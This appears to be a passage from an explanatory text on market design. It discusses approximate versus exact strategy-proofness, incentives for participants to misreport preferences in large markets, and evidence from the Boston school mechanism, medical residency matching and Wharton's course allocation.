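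The other factor is how much a participant loses by lying slightly. In the exchange economy, a slight exaggeration loses them almost nothing, so some lie benefits them at every finite market size. Under the probabilistic serial rule, the loss from eating the wrong object can make honesty exactly optimal. It is the only rule in the table with such a guarantee for participants who could gain by lying in a smaller market.

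### Is a small gain small enough?

Nguyen and colleagues object that approximate guarantees limit each participant's gain from lying separately and rely on the assumption that she will settle for a nearly optimal report. If every participant could gain slightly by lying, these guarantees don't ensure that anyone will tell the truth. They add that even a small proportion of false reports can move the outcome far from what the theory predicts. Their standard, uniform strategy-proofness, meets the first objection by requiring honesty to be exactly optimal for everyone with high probability.

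The second objection also applies to exact strategy-proofness (SP), under which no lie is better than the truth but some may be just as good. Suppose 1,020 buyers each want one of 1,000 units and value it at 1, and the price is the highest losing bid. The auction is SP, and if everyone bids honestly, the price is 1. Buyers gain nothing at that price, so they lose nothing by bidding zero instead. If 20 of them do so, the highest losing bid is zero, and the seller's revenue falls from 1,000 to zero.

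A common reply to the first objection is that lying takes effort. A participant who wants to exploit a price she can barely move has to learn what others are likely to report and work out her best response. Suppose this effort lowers her utility by one percent of its range. In an envy-free market with two equally common types, she can gain at most about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ of that range, so lying isn't worth the effort with more than about 6,400 participants. Under the probabilistic serial rule, even a participant who knew everyone's rankings might be unable to compute her best lie.

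This reply is weaker when participants can share the research. Boston parents passed on advice about safe second choices at meetings, and a consultant could sell the same research to many clients. Under the Boston mechanism, such advice benefits even a family acting alone, however large the city. Under an SP-L mechanism, it does little for one client acting alone in a large market, but if one percent of the market follows it, the clients' combined influence doesn't shrink as the market grows.

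In the uniform double auction and the square-root exchange economy, if every trader misreports for even the smallest gain, the resulting loss per trader falls with the square of the market's size. These results answer the objection there, but they depend on outcomes changing gradually with the reports, and in the example with 1,020 buyers the outcome jumps.

Exact strategy-proofness doesn't guarantee honest reports. Azevedo and Budish cite survey evidence from Alex Rees-Jones that some American medical students misreport in the residency match, although honesty is a dominant strategy for them. Rees-Jones thinks this is partly because they misunderstand the rules. In laboratory experiments, Shengwu Li found that participants misreported significantly less when they could easily see why honesty was best. If people lie because they don't understand a mechanism, a simple rule that leaves a tiny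 possible gain from lying may produce more honest reports than a complicated rule that leaves none.

Explanation can also help persuade students to report truthfully. Wharton's administrators had worried about how easily students could manipulate the old auction, but they were not concerned that the new mechanism was only SP-L. Their training slides told students that they could not influence prices because "you are only one of 1600 students". This advice is an approximation, and students have reason to follow it only if the possible gains from misreporting are small at their own school. The searches for profitable misreports in course allocation found that the size of these gains can depend on details of the algorithm that don't affect whether the large-market theorem applies.
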